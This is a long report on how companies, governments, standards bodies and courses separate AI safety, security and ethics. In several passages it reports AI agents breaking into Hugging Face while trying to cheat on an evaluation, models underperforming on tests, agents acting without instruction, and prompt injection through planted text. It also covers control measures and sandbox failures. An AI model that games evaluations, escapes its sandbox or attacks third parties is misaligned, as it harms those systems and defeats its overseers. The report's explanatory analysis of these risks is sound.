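Constantin's more important point was that no single team now had the whole picture. That matters because risks can combine. A model that is fairly good at hacking is more worrying if it can also improve itself, but a specialist who sees only one of those results may judge it tolerable, and so may a specialist who sees only the other. Jain, however, receives both results, and OpenAI had not yet named her when Constantin wrote the original article. It isn't public whether she has the time and staff to assess the results together.

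The departures and one return since then don't settle the matter either. ETV Bharat lists Heidecke and OpenAI's ethics chief, Chloe Bakalar, among those who had recently left. In early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of the safety reports that accompany major releases, resigned and wrote in *The Atlantic* that OpenAI's culture was broken. Later that month Madry announced his return, to work on safety with the chief scientist. Infobae quotes him as saying that safety now had to become a central priority. Robinson's criticism deserves more weight than an outsider's guess because he worked there, but it concerns the culture as a whole and doesn't show what the July changes did.

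### Google moves a responsibility team

In August 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Google would move a team of about 90 people from Google DeepMind, its main AI laboratory, to its global affairs division, which handles lobbying and public policy. The move would put more distance between the people who build the models and this team, which tests models for nuclear, biological and chemical risks and studies how chatbots affect users psychologically.

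Some staff feared that the move would make their research less independent and limit their access to the developers of Gemini, Google's main family of models. Without that access, they might not know which questions to ask. According to Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*, some asked to transfer to research teams staying in DeepMind, and Google refused. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) also mentions a fear that the team would be worse at spotting cybersecurity threats in new models.

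Google said that bringing its responsibility teams closer together would strengthen their influence on the safety of its models and products. *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind* (2026), a Russian news report, summarises assurances from Helen King, the DeepMind vice-president who leads the team. The team would keep its direction, size, computing resources and access to DeepMind, and Google would continue to support outside publication of its research.

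In 2024, Google had made nearly the opposite argument. *Building for our AI future* announced that responsible AI teams in Google's research division would move into DeepMind "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled". Both arguments can be true, because a team can't sit beside every group it works with. But by Google's earlier reasoning, the 2026 move has a drawback, which King's promise of continued access would have to make up for.

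The effect on the team's independence is also less obvious than the staff's fears suggest. In global affairs, the team no longer belongs to the laboratory that wants to release Gemini, which could make it easier to object to a launch. But the move creates a new conflict of interest, because the team's new colleagues have to persuade governments that Google's models are safe, and a report that Gemini helps with chemical weapons would make that harder.

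Google also moved an earlier team, an AI ethics group of about 30 people called Responsible Innovation, to global affairs in 2022, and its staff had similar worries. Google split the group after its founder left her post. *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog*, a WIRED report, says that a tenth of the staff stayed where they were and the rest went to trust and safety, another part of global affairs. Nobody appears to have lost a job. This precedent is a reason to doubt the new arrangement will last, though it doesn't show that Google's reviews got worse.

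The reports on the 90-person team all appeared before its move, which was due in early September, so they contain predictions from both sides but no results. Outsiders could check one of King's assurances by counting the team's publications before and after the move, but they would need Google or the staff to describe the team's access to developers.

Google still does research on controlling future systems at DeepMind, while much of its work on dangerous uses and on effects on users goes elsewhere. The Observer's *Google DeepMind’s 3 Founders Are Now Shaping A.I. From Very Different Posts* (2026) says that Shane Legg, one of DeepMind's founders, leads the laboratory's technical teams for AGI safety.

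### Anthropic and Microsoft

The Anthropic job advertisements described earlier suggest that the company places people who study models in alignment research and people who prevent abuse of the models in Safeguards. The advertisements don't show which executives settle disagreements between the two groups.

Mustafa Suleyman heads Microsoft AI, which makes consumer products such as the Copilot assistant. The Observer reports that he also wrote Microsoft's draft AI code of conduct, which is meant to keep advanced models under human control. He should know which rules are practical, but he also oversees products that the rules could delay, so it matters who enforces them. His authorship alone doesn't show who does, or how Microsoft divides work on security, safety and responsible AI.

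### Better signs of a team's authority

Whether a team keeps its name doesn't show how much influence it has, so it is more useful to know who can delay a release. In September, OpenAI rated its Astra model "Critical", the highest level of cyber risk in its Preparedness Framework, and said it had delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened and tested protections. So someone at OpenAI could still slow down a model after the disputed changes in July. Infobae didn't say who in its report on the announcement, and executives may have acted because of the Hugging Face attack rather than on the advice of Preparedness staff.

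The number of releases a team delays is hard to interpret, because a team that never delays a release may have no power, or it may get problems fixed early enough that it never needs to.

A committee that doesn't appear on a chart of departments can also hold power. *Navigating the Ethical Use and Governance of AI*, a set of slides (Belias, 2024), describes a Responsibility and Safety Council that evaluates Google DeepMind's research, projects and collaborations. If a project needs the council's approval to go ahead, the council may matter more than where the 90 people work. But "evaluates" could equally mean that the council gives opinions that managers can ignore.

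Another sign is who sees a model before launch, and how early. In a report published on the OECD's transparency website, Google says that it "may use additional external evaluators" when it needs their expertise to judge how close a model is to a dangerous level of capability. This wording leaves the choice to Google. Timing matters as much as access, because if evaluators get a model three days before launch and find a fault that takes two weeks to fix, their work protects users only if the company is willing to postpone the launch.

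The last sign is whether the company records its specialists' advice and responds to it. Outsiders rarely see such records. One exception is OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face attack, which includes the staff's advice about the June alarm, but OpenAI published the report only after the damage was done.

A company could use its own records to check how moving a team affected the team's influence. Suppose that in the year before the move, product groups adopt 30 of the team's 40 recommendations, reject six with written reasons and ignore four. If they ignore 15 out of 40 the following year, the team has probably lost influence. If they still ignore only four, it may have kept its influence, or it may have stopped asking for changes it didn't expect to get.

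## How do governments, laws and standards draw the lines?

Britain and the United States both announced AI safety institutes in 2023, and by June 2025 both governments had removed "safety" from the institutes' names. Both institutes kept working on models that misbehave without an attacker, which is safety in the narrow sense. But British ministers openly set bias aside, and the American institute's new list of tasks doesn't mention it.

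### The British institute

In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the new name reflects a focus on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". The institute also gained a criminal misuse team, which works with the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing.

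"Security" in the institute's new name means national security and protection from crime, which is different from protecting AI systems against attack. The institute's remit includes fraud by people who use a chatbot without attacking it, so the new name covers much of what others call AI safety in the broad sense.

Kyle said that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. Ten days later, in a letter to the chair of the House of Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that other programmes in his department would deal with bias. He named the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports ways of reducing discrimination, and the department's work on AI assurance. He also wrote that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from malicious people, and that Britain must not ignore these risks.

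The institute's later work fits that letter better than it fits the new name. In July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, a £15 million fund for research on making AI systems behave as intended. In 2026 it was hiring for the team, mentioned earlier, that studies whether models perform worse on tests than they could. The institute now describes its mission, without using the word "security", as giving governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI. So cybersecurity was at most a small part of the change, despite TechRadar's headline, *UK renames AI Security Institute, drops "safety" in pivot to cybersecurity*.

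What happened to the work on bias is less clear. Kyle had told people worried about bias that his department would handle it. That answer is out of date, because in July 2026 the government announced that it would divide the functions of his old department among other ministries and move the institute to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister. The UK government's fact sheet, *Machinery of Government changes*, doesn't say who takes over the Fairness Innovation Challenge or the work on assurance.

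Critics of the new name had different worries. GovInsider's *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute* quotes the technology site The Register, which summed up the policy as "Enjoy your biased, racist AI", as long as nobody used it for terrorism or sex crimes. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, was more concerned about military uses. In *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition*, she warned that officials might apply superficial checks "under the banner of security" and approve systems before they were ready. She wanted evaluations to be independent of industry partnerships. Her request was reasonable, since the press release about the new name also announced a government partnership with Anthropic, whose models the institute evaluates.

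### The American institute and its two new names

In June 2025 the US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) complains that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security", but most of the tasks it gives the center concern national security. The center was to agree on voluntary tests with developers, concentrate on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and look for hidden backdoors in foreign models. It was also to oppose foreign rules that burden American companies. The statement uses the word "safety" only in the institute's old name.

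Carvao (2025) found Lutnick's language somewhat contradictory, because the center was supposed to hold innovators to national security standards without limiting them. FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* described the center's main role as "more or less the same", and MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, welcomed the fact that the core mission continued as a sign of bipartisan support.

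For about a year, the center's work supported the second reading. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026). Developers often gave it models with weakened safeguards so that it could test the models' full abilities. It still had a head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment research at OpenAI. Its research blog includes a post on models that cheat in evaluations, as OpenAI's agents were trying to do when they broke into Hugging Face.

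The center's name changed a second time after an executive order in late September 2026 told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Researchers use "superintelligence" only for hypothetical systems, but TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’* explains that the order applies the new term to the same technologies that American law already calls AI. A hospital's triage assistant would therefore count as super intelligence, however poorly it performed. NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists six tasks for the center that are almost word for word those of 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI".

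Other changes in 2026 matter more than either name. In June the administration stopped the center from publishing its assessments of models, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. In November Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) cited two unnamed former officials as saying that staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear the White House could alter or mute findings to please the industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the center more attention and money. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research group, thinks that treating model safety as a national security matter overshadows risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights.

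The center could use the money. The Associated Press puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's, while Transformer puts the British budget at almost six times the American one. Neither body can force a developer to act on its findings, but Transformer found that recent safety reports from OpenAI and Anthropic listed several vulnerabilities discovered by the British institute and none by the American center.

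### Is the system the target or the source?

American officials are also working out how to classify AI incidents, and their distinctions are close to those researchers draw. At a NIST workshop in May 2026, Raunak and Cihon (2026) presented *AI Incident Management*, which separates work on attacks on AI systems from work on misuse and malfunction. NIST may split its guidance the same way. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, the agency is considering a Part A on cybersecurity incidents and a possible Part B on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions. Neither part has a deadline.

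Part B would group misuse with malfunction, as the broad definition of safety in the *International AI Safety Report* does. A biased ranking would probably belong in Part B too, if NIST includes it at all. At the same workshop, slides from In-Q-Tel (2026), which invests in technology for American intelligence agencies, listed discrimination and user error among unintentional failures.

In October, NIST and two security agencies issued guidance that adds a category for rogue agents, the "control incident". National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that an AI system is the target in a cybersecurity incident but the source in a control incident, in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take. If a prompt injection caused the actions, the agencies treat them as instructed. The Hugging Face break-in would be a control incident at OpenAI and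 a cybersecurity incident at Hugging Face, much as Qi and colleagues' approach suggests. Investigators can apply this rule without deciding whether a program can have intent, but they have to find out whether somebody planted an instruction, which may take a while.

### The NIST framework and its trade-offs

Most organisations will never deal with a government institute. They are more likely to use published standards, and the most general of these is NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from 2023. It lists seven properties of a trustworthy AI system:

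- valid and reliable
- safe
- secure and resilient
- accountable and transparent
- explainable and interpretable
- privacy-enhanced
- fair, with harmful bias managed

"Safe" means the system doesn't endanger life, health, property or the environment under defined conditions. "Secure" covers confidentiality, integrity and availability, and "resilient" means the system can withstand unexpected events or changes. On fairness, the framework notes that bias can arise without prejudice or intent to discriminate. A system can have one of these properties and lack another. The hospital's assistant, for example, ran normally but ranked one group too low.

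The properties can also conflict. In one of the framework's examples, a privacy technique makes a system less accurate when data is scarce, which may in turn affect fairness. The framework doesn't rank the properties or give a formula for such cases. It organises the work into four functions: an organisation decides who is responsible ("govern"), describes the system's purpose and the people it affects ("map"), tests the system ("measure") and decides what to do about the risks ("manage"). The organisation can measure how large a trade-off is, but the decision depends on the values at stake in that setting, and the organisation should make it openly and be able to justify it.

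The hospital's managers would have to choose a setting for the message filter and record their reasons. I think this is about as much as a general framework can offer, because a children's hospital and a car dealer should weigh the same error differently. But the organisation that chooses the setting may not be the one harmed by it, and a voluntary framework gives no say to a patient whose message is blocked.

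Sector versions can be more specific. In February 2026 a partnership led by the US Treasury published one for finance with 230 controls, which Mondaq's *Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework* describes. The controls include checking a supplier's security and privacy, auditing whether a system complies with the law, and asking affected people about possible harm. A bank could use the list to divide work among its security engineer, its responsible AI lead and its governance staff, though this framework is voluntary too.

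### What the cybersecurity profile adds

In December 2025 NIST published a preliminary draft of its Cyber AI Profile, which applies the agency's general Cybersecurity Framework to AI. Mondaq's *NIST Issues Preliminary Draft Of Cyber AI Profile* describes three focus areas: protecting AI systems ("Secure"), using AI to protect other systems ("Defend"), and resisting attackers who use AI ("Thwart"). Only "Secure" is AI security as this report uses the term.

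For each focus area, the draft covers the six functions of the Cybersecurity Framework: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. For each specific outcome under these functions, it suggests considerations and assigns a priority from 1 to 3. This guidance is its main addition to the 2023 framework, which says a system should be secure but leaves a security team to work out where to start.

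Even this profile covers more than attacks. *AI Risk Meets Cyber Governance* (Betancourt, 2026) mentions a recommendation that teams should know which parts of the business rely on AI and be able to respond when it makes errors. A security team that follows the profile will therefore also do some safety work.

NIST still listed its Cyber AI Profile as a draft in August 2026, when it published the *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop #1* (Megas, Patrick and Snyder, 2026). Another workshop report lists the need for a consistent AI taxonomy among the themes participants raised (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2026). NIST is also preparing "control overlays", which adapt its existing catalogue of security measures to AI systems.

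### ISO/IEC 42001, OWASP and MITRE ATLAS

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, covers how an organisation manages AI. The organisation has to set a policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks, consider how its systems affect individuals and society, and keep improving. An outside auditor can certify that it does these things. The standard covers security, safety and fairness, but it doesn't specify how accurate or fair a system has to be. A certified hospital has a process for finding a biased ranking but may still be using one, so a buyer should ask for test results as well as the certificate.

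The security organisation OWASP publishes a much more practical list, the ten most important risks for applications built on language models. Prompt injection comes first in the 2025 edition, which also includes poisoned data, leaks of sensitive information and weaknesses in components from suppliers, but has no separate entry for discrimination. Two entries don't require an attacker. "Misinformation" covers false answers that people rely on, and "excessive agency" covers systems with more permissions or autonomy than they need. If the hospital's assistant only needs to rank patients but can also delete records, it might delete one because of a planted instruction or a mistake. Removing the permission prevents both.

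MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue maintained by the American non-profit MITRE, is narrower. It describes how adversaries attack AI systems, based on real incidents and red-team demonstrations. It sorts methods by the attacker's purpose at each stage, such as gathering information, getting access or stealing a model. Red teams can use it to plan tests, and defenders can use it to check which attacks they would notice. It is little help with the missed rare illness or the biased ranking, because neither involves an adversary.

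A team working only from ATLAS could thus miss two of the hospital's three original failures. OWASP's list would help with some harmful mistakes, and ISO/IEC 42001 would require somebody to consider the effects on patients. None of the three specifies how large a gap between groups is acceptable.

### One hiring tool under the EU AI Act

Laws can assign duties to particular people, which voluntary standards can't. The EU AI Act treats AI that filters job applications or evaluates candidates as high-risk. Suppose a software company sells a tool that reads CVs and ranks applicants, and a public hospital buys it to help choose nurses. The Act calls the software company the provider and the hospital the deployer. The table follows the Act as adopted in 2024.

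| Problem | Article | What the Act requires | Who must act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managers' past decisions, which the tool learned from, favoured people without career breaks | 10 | Examine the data for bias that could lead to discrimination, and take steps against it | The software company |
| The tool misreads CVs with an unusual layout | 15 | State how accurate the tool is, and make it resilient to errors and faults | The software company |
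| An applicant hides an instruction in a CV | 15 | Make the tool resilient to outsiders who try to change its output | The software company |
| Recruiters accept every ranking without checking it | 14 and 26 | Make human oversight possible, and assign competent people to do it | The software company for the design, the hospital for the staff |
| Some applicants lose a fair chance of a job | 27 | Assess the effects on fundamental rights before first use | The hospital |

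Article 15 of the EU AI Act covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, but in separate paragraphs. One paragraph covers errors and faults, and the next covers unauthorised people who exploit a weakness, for example by poisoning training data. This resembles sorting failures by intent. But the company that made the tool has to deal with both kinds, so it can't refuse to fix a weakness by arguing that the failure falls under the other paragraph. Article 9 also requires the company to run a single risk management process for health, safety and fundamental rights.

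Article 10 of the EU AI Act gives the provider the first duty to look for bias because the provider has the training data. The Act lets providers use sensitive information, such as ethnic origin, to detect and correct bias, but only under strict conditions. This partly solves the problem that gaps between groups are hard to measure without knowing who belongs to which group.

But the company can't foresee every hospital's applicants. Its data may represent nurses trained in one country, while this hospital recruits many from abroad. Under Article 27, the hospital has to describe who is likely to be affected, what could harm them, who will oversee the tool and how people can complain. It must also tell applicants it is using the tool. Articles 10 and 27 cover different parts of the same fairness problem, so neither party's assessment replaces the other's.

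Article 27 has a large gap because it applies only to public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and some users in banking and insurance. A supermarket that used the same tool to hire cashiers wouldn't have to write the assessment, although its applicants have the same rights. Companies that make hiring tools also check their own compliance with the Act's requirements, without an outside body.

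The Act does treat some unfairness as seriously as physical harm. Its definition of a serious incident includes both serious damage to someone's health and a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. If the tool turns out to have caused unlawful discrimination, the company may have to report it to the authorities. In this respect, the Act covers bias more firmly than the American plans for incident guidance do.

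None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to apply in August 2026, but the Omnibus, an amending law that took effect in July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and to August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. Existing laws on discrimination and personal data still protect an applicant whom the tool rejects in the meantime. But the applicant may find it hard to prove a violation, because the company doesn't yet have to examine its data or document what it found.

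### General-purpose models

The Act divides the subject differently for developers of the largest general-purpose models. These are models that can do many kinds of task, such as the one the hiring tool might run on. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm across the EU, if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) per token (a word or piece of a word) in the training text. A model with 200 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens would therefore take about 6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, just over the threshold.

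Article 55 gives the developer of such a model four main duties: to evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing; to assess and reduce systemic risks; to report serious incidents; and to protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity. The first two are mostly safety in the broad sense and the last is security, and the same company is responsible for all four. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Omnibus's delay for high-risk systems doesn't affect them.

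Safety and security duties are worth putting side by side because neither can replace the other. A developer may train a model to refuse requests for help with weapons, but a thief who copies the model can remove that training, and the safety evaluation then no longer applies to the stolen copy. A well-guarded model still needs the evaluation because it can give dangerous help to a paying customer.

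Ethics is less prominent here. Systemic risk can include harm to fundamental rights, but the "Safety and Security" chapter of the EU's voluntary code of practice for these developers (July 2025) singles out four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Discrimination isn't one of them, though developers are supposed to consider other risks too. The developer of the model behind the hiring tool might therefore test thoroughly whether it helps with weapons but not check how it ranks nurses. Checking the rankings falls to the company selling the tool, but Article 10 won't require this until December 2027.

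## How do universities and professional certificates teach the distinction?

Teachers classify the same topic differently, so a computing student may learn about biased algorithms as a matter of ethics, safety or security. To compare programmes, it helps to ask which of the three terms each one uses, who runs it, what it covers and what its students produce.

### What every computer science student should learn

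Many universities base their computer science degrees on guidelines from the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the IEEE Computer Society, and the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. The current edition, CS2023, is online as ACM's *Computer Science* (2025). It divides the subject into 17 knowledge areas and recommends 270 hours of classroom teaching for every student. Most areas have further hours for students who want more depth.

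| Knowledge area | Hours for every student | Core hours in the 2013 edition | Further hours for depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence | 12 | 10 | 18 |
| Security | 6 | 9 | 35 |
| Society, Ethics, and the Profession | 18 | 16 | 14 |

The 2013 edition let universities leave out up to a fifth of its less essential core topics, so the two sets of core hours aren't strictly comparable. Six hours also understates how much students should learn about security, because ACM's chapter *Security (SEC)* relies on about 28 more hours from other areas, such as the mathematics behind cryptography.

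ACM's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* chapter sets aside no hours specifically for AI safety. It gives three of its 12 hours to applications and their effects on society. Students learn how bias gets into data, algorithms and tests, and get an overview of fairness, privacy, explainability and human oversight. The chapter never uses the word "safety", but on the University of Pennsylvania's *AI Education* page, Eric Eaton, who chaired the committee that wrote the chapter, says its responsible AI content includes safety.

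Eaton's description is partly right. The chapter covers badly specified problems, unintended consequences and the shortcomings of large language models, all of which matter for safety in the narrow sense. But it doesn't mention alignment or reward hacking, so a university could follow it closely without explaining why OpenAI's agents tried to cheat on their test.

Students will hear the word "safety" used differently in other classes. In programming, "type safety" stops a program from treating one kind of data as another, such as a name as a number. ACM's *SEP CS Core*, apparently a draft list of ethics topics, mentions software safety as something professionals may be accountable or liable for.

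Under the security chapter, every student should learn how attackers and defenders can use AI, but protecting AI systems themselves comes up only in the further hours. The examples given there of security risks in AI systems are biased algorithms, biased data and copyright violation. None of these requires an attacker, so Lin and colleagues would put the bias under safety.

Some of the required security teaching does apply to AI. Students learn about SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a form that expects ordinary data, such as a name. Prompt injection works similarly. Programmers can largely prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the data to the database separately, but language models have no such separation between instructions and data. Knowing about SQL injection can therefore help students understand how prompt injection works and why it can't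 be prevented in the same way.

Another required topic is how to build systems that stay dependable despite "errors, accidents, or malicious adversaries". This teaches safety and security together, as engineers often have to handle both at work.

CS2023 is also dated. Its examples of language models are ChatGPT and Bard "as of 2023", and it tells teachers to keep up with newer developments themselves. ACM has agreed to consider a suggestion to give AI more hours in the next edition.

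Accreditation can put more pressure on universities than guidelines can. CSAB's *Approved and Proposed Computing Criteria Changes* (2026) contains new criteria for AI and machine learning degrees seeking accreditation from ABET, an American body. Students would take at least 42 credit hours of AI and computing, covering seven fundamental topics, including "Secure, ethical, and responsible AI". Safety isn't named here either. The criteria set no minimum time for the topic, so one university could teach a full course on it and another only a few lectures. According to CSAB (2026), ABET's computing commission approved the criteria in July, and a final vote is due on 6 November 2026. If the criteria pass, they will take effect in autumn 2027.

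### Should ethics have its own course?

During the drafting of CS2023, a reviewer asked for a separate unit on the ethics and social effects of AI, as well as coverage of ethical issues in every other unit. The committee instead spread ethics through all the AI topics, according to ACM's *AI Beta Revision Report* (2023). Units with particular ethical problems, such as those that deal with personal data, list them. The others rely on a general unit on applications and social impact, which the committee also wants teachers to combine with technical material. For example, a class learning about decision trees could apply one to land use and then assess who would gain or lose.

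Amruth Kumar, who co-chaired the CS2023 project, goes further in IT Brew's *Why Prof Amruth Kumar wants to make ethics unavoidable in computer science* (2024), arguing that students should meet ethical questions in every computing course. They would consider privacy in a databases course, credit for image creators in a graphics course, and sustainability in a high-performance computing course.

This approach is meant to help students see an ethical question as part of the technical decision that raises it. A student who has just chosen a target for a triage program is well placed to ask whether the cost of care is a fair measure of illness. In a separate course two years later, the same student may treat the question as one for philosophers. But a databases lecturer may know little about ethics and drop the topic when the course falls behind schedule. A separate course at least has a teacher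 responsible for it and an exam students must pass.

CS2023 allows either approach. Most of its knowledge areas contain a unit on ethics, but all 18 required hours belong to the area on society and ethics. Each university decides how to distribute those hours, so it could put all 18 in one course or two in each of nine courses.

Kumar's argument is an opinion about teaching, and a student survey wouldn't be enough to test it. Students who say they feel more confident about ethics may not be any better at noticing a problem. A stronger test would randomly assign classes to study ethics either within a technical course or for the same number of hours in a separate course. Months later, all the students would get an unfamiliar case, such as a program that ranks patients by cost. Markers would record whether each student noticed the problem, without knowing which class the student had attended.

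Such a study would have to be fairly large. Suppose 45% of students taught within a technical course spot the flaw, against 30% of those taught in a separate course. With 50 students in each group, the margin of error is about 19 percentage points, so the true difference could be from 4 points in favour of the separate course to 34 points in favour of the technical course. With 400 in each group, the margin falls to about 7 points. A real study would need even more students, because students in the same class share a teacher, so their results aren't independent.

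### One week on all three at Edinburgh

The University of Edinburgh's course Case Studies in AI Ethics covers security, privacy and safety together in its seventh week. The slides for that class, *Security, Privacy & Safety of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), begin with words from Welsh, German, French, Arabic and Chinese, presumably because each word can mean either "safety" or "security".

The class then covers whether security is an ethical issue, using examples such as a ransomware attack on an American oil pipeline. It teaches that defenders should invest enough in security and care more about fixing a problem than about their reputation, while attackers should choose legitimate targets and give companies time to repair a weakness. The slides mark words such as "enough", "legitimate" and "time" as matters of ethical balance. A purely technical course might teach students how to find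 a weakness without discussing how long to wait before publishing it.

Next come five attacks on machine learning, which the slides divide between security and privacy. One of the privacy attacks is membership inference, in which somebody queries a model repeatedly to find out whether a particular record was in its training data. Students then discuss three invented cases:

- A researcher publishes a model that predicts fringe political beliefs from an activist group's emails.
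- A security company trains a program to recognise malware using old samples.
- A regulator orders a car insurer to put its pricing model online for anyone to use.

In the activists' case, membership inference might reveal whose emails the researcher used. But a government could also use the model as intended to look for people with unpopular beliefs. Preventing the attack wouldn't prevent that use, so students have to ask whether the researcher should have published the model at all. In the insurer's case, openness conflicts with security because it could let customers check whether prices are fair but also let competitors query the model and train a copy.

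The terms "security" and "safety" become harder to separate when the class turns to language models. One slide is headed "How to secure* an LLM", and the asterisk points to the invented word "safetyize". The slides then list alignment training, filters and system prompts (a developer's standing instructions to a model) as three ways to secure a model. Many safety researchers would call alignment training the centre of their own field.

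Students also do a five-minute exercise with an imaginary children's chatbot that is supposed to avoid politics. Its filter blocks prompts that contain explicit words or a hostile tone. It also blocks answers that mention politicians or contain anything resembling a credit card number, a password or an email address ending in ".com". Students have to write prompts that the filter wrongly blocks and prompts that it wrongly lets through. For example, a child who asks who the first American president was would get no answer, while a child who asks which party is best might get a political answer that names no politician. The filter would also miss an email address ending in ".org".

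This short exercise is useful for all three fields. Getting around the filter is a small attack, counting how often it blocks something wrongly is an evaluation, and asking which children it blocks most often would be a first step in studying fairness.

The slides also show how the distinction affects people who report flaws. A study of disclosure policies by Piao, Li and Woods found that 36% of AI vendors had no public channel for reports. Among policies that addressed each type of flaw, 71% accepted reports of prompt injection, but only 27% accepted jailbreaks and 17% accepted hallucinations. Vendors were inconsistent about harmful outputs and false statements, and often treated them as safety problems rather than security problems. A researcher who finds a jailbreak may get no reward because the company has classified it as a safety problem.

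Covering so much in one week leaves little time for each topic. A student who has spent five minutes on a filter knows that filters fail, but probably couldn't build a better one.

### Courses on AI safety and alignment

University courses devoted to alignment are recent. *About This Course* describes one that ran in early 2024. As far as its teacher knew, this was only the fifth time a major university had taught the subject as a regular course. All but one of the others had started in the previous six months. The field had developed mostly outside universities, so many of its basic ideas were scattered across the internet in forms that newcomers found hard to absorb or evaluate.

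*AI Safety & Alignment*, a graduate seminar at Princeton, is meant for students with extensive preparation in machine learning. Its topics include accountability, mathematical methods for alignment, the mind-body problem as applied to AI, and forecasts of AI's economic impact. Students present selected readings. The seminar leaves out fairness, an important topic that other courses cover.

That is a sensible way to avoid repetition, as long as students also take one of the other courses. But alignment is hard to teach without asking whose values a system should follow. The 2024 course was due to cover this question using social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision.

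In the October 2025 slides described earlier, Lin and colleagues make fairness and ethics one of four "pillars" of AI safety research, alongside value alignment, robustness and the long-term safety of AGI. They also compare an AI system to a building, where fire escapes, sound foundations and wheelchair ramps belong to safety, while locks, alarms and cameras belong to security. The Princeton seminar, by contrast, does not include fairness.

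The ramp is an odd example of safety, since a building without one may be safe and still keep some people out. The comparison works better for security, and it also shows how safety and security can conflict, because a locked door that keeps burglars out can trap people in a fire.

### A textbook that separates alignment from control

The French Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA (CeSIA) has *sécurité* in its name, but its online textbook uses the term "AI safety". The textbook's chapter *Definitions* defines this as making sure that AI systems don't harm people or the environment, whether "inadvertently or deliberately". Alignment is narrower and excludes misuse and harm to society as a whole. AI ethics examines moral principles, including fairness, human dignity and the possible rights of AI systems, but the chapter mostly leaves the subject aside. Its list of definitions has no entry for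 security.

The list does include AI control, which means monitoring and restraining a system in case it acts against people's interests. Alignment is meant to prevent a system from having the wrong goals, while control limits the damage if it has them anyway. The textbook cites Redwood Research, which argues that control may be enough for systems at roughly human level, even if superintelligence would require alignment.

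In these terms, the Hugging Face break-in involved failures of both alignment and control. A security engineer would call the control failure a hole in the sandbox, so students of AI safety and computer security may learn about the same protective measures under different names.

### Training outside universities

People can also learn about AI safety without enrolling in a degree. BlueDot Impact, a non-profit that trains people for careers it considers high-impact, offered a structured introduction in 2023, when few universities did. The outline for its *AI Alignment* course began with an introduction to machine learning, followed by artificial general intelligence and badly specified rewards. Participants debated the ideas with one another and explored what they could do next in the field. The course may have changed since then.

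MATS Research, whose interviews with employers were mentioned earlier, serves people at a later stage. Its fellows do a research project with a mentor, so they finish with work that an employer can read.

### What the certificates test

Professional certificates are mostly for people who already work in security, privacy or compliance. Their exam outlines show how the organisations that award them divide the subject. ISACA and CompTIA, which certifies IT workers, publish the weight of each part:

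| Certificate | Parts of the exam | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| ISACA Advanced in AI Security Management | Governance and programme management | 31% |
| | Risk management | 31% |
| | Technologies and controls | 38% |
| CompTIA SecAI+ | Basic AI concepts for cybersecurity | 17% |
| | Securing AI systems | 40% |
| | Using AI in security work | 24% |
| | Governance, risk and compliance | 19% |

ISACA's certificate has "security" in its title, but 62% of the exam is about governance and risk. That suits the managers it is meant for, who must already hold an established security qualification. CompTIA's exam is more technical, but almost a quarter of it tests whether candidates can use AI to protect other systems. Candidates could do well on those questions without knowing how to protect an AI system, such as a hospital's triage assistant, from a planted letter.

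IAPP's certificate for AI governance professionals has four parts of fairly similar weight: the foundations of AI governance, the relevant laws and standards, the development of AI systems, and their deployment. It is the closest of the three certificates to AI ethics, since candidates have to know about harm to individuals and groups. But it covers these harms mainly through the duties of organisations. Candidates learn when a company needs an impact assessment, but they don't have to write one to pass.

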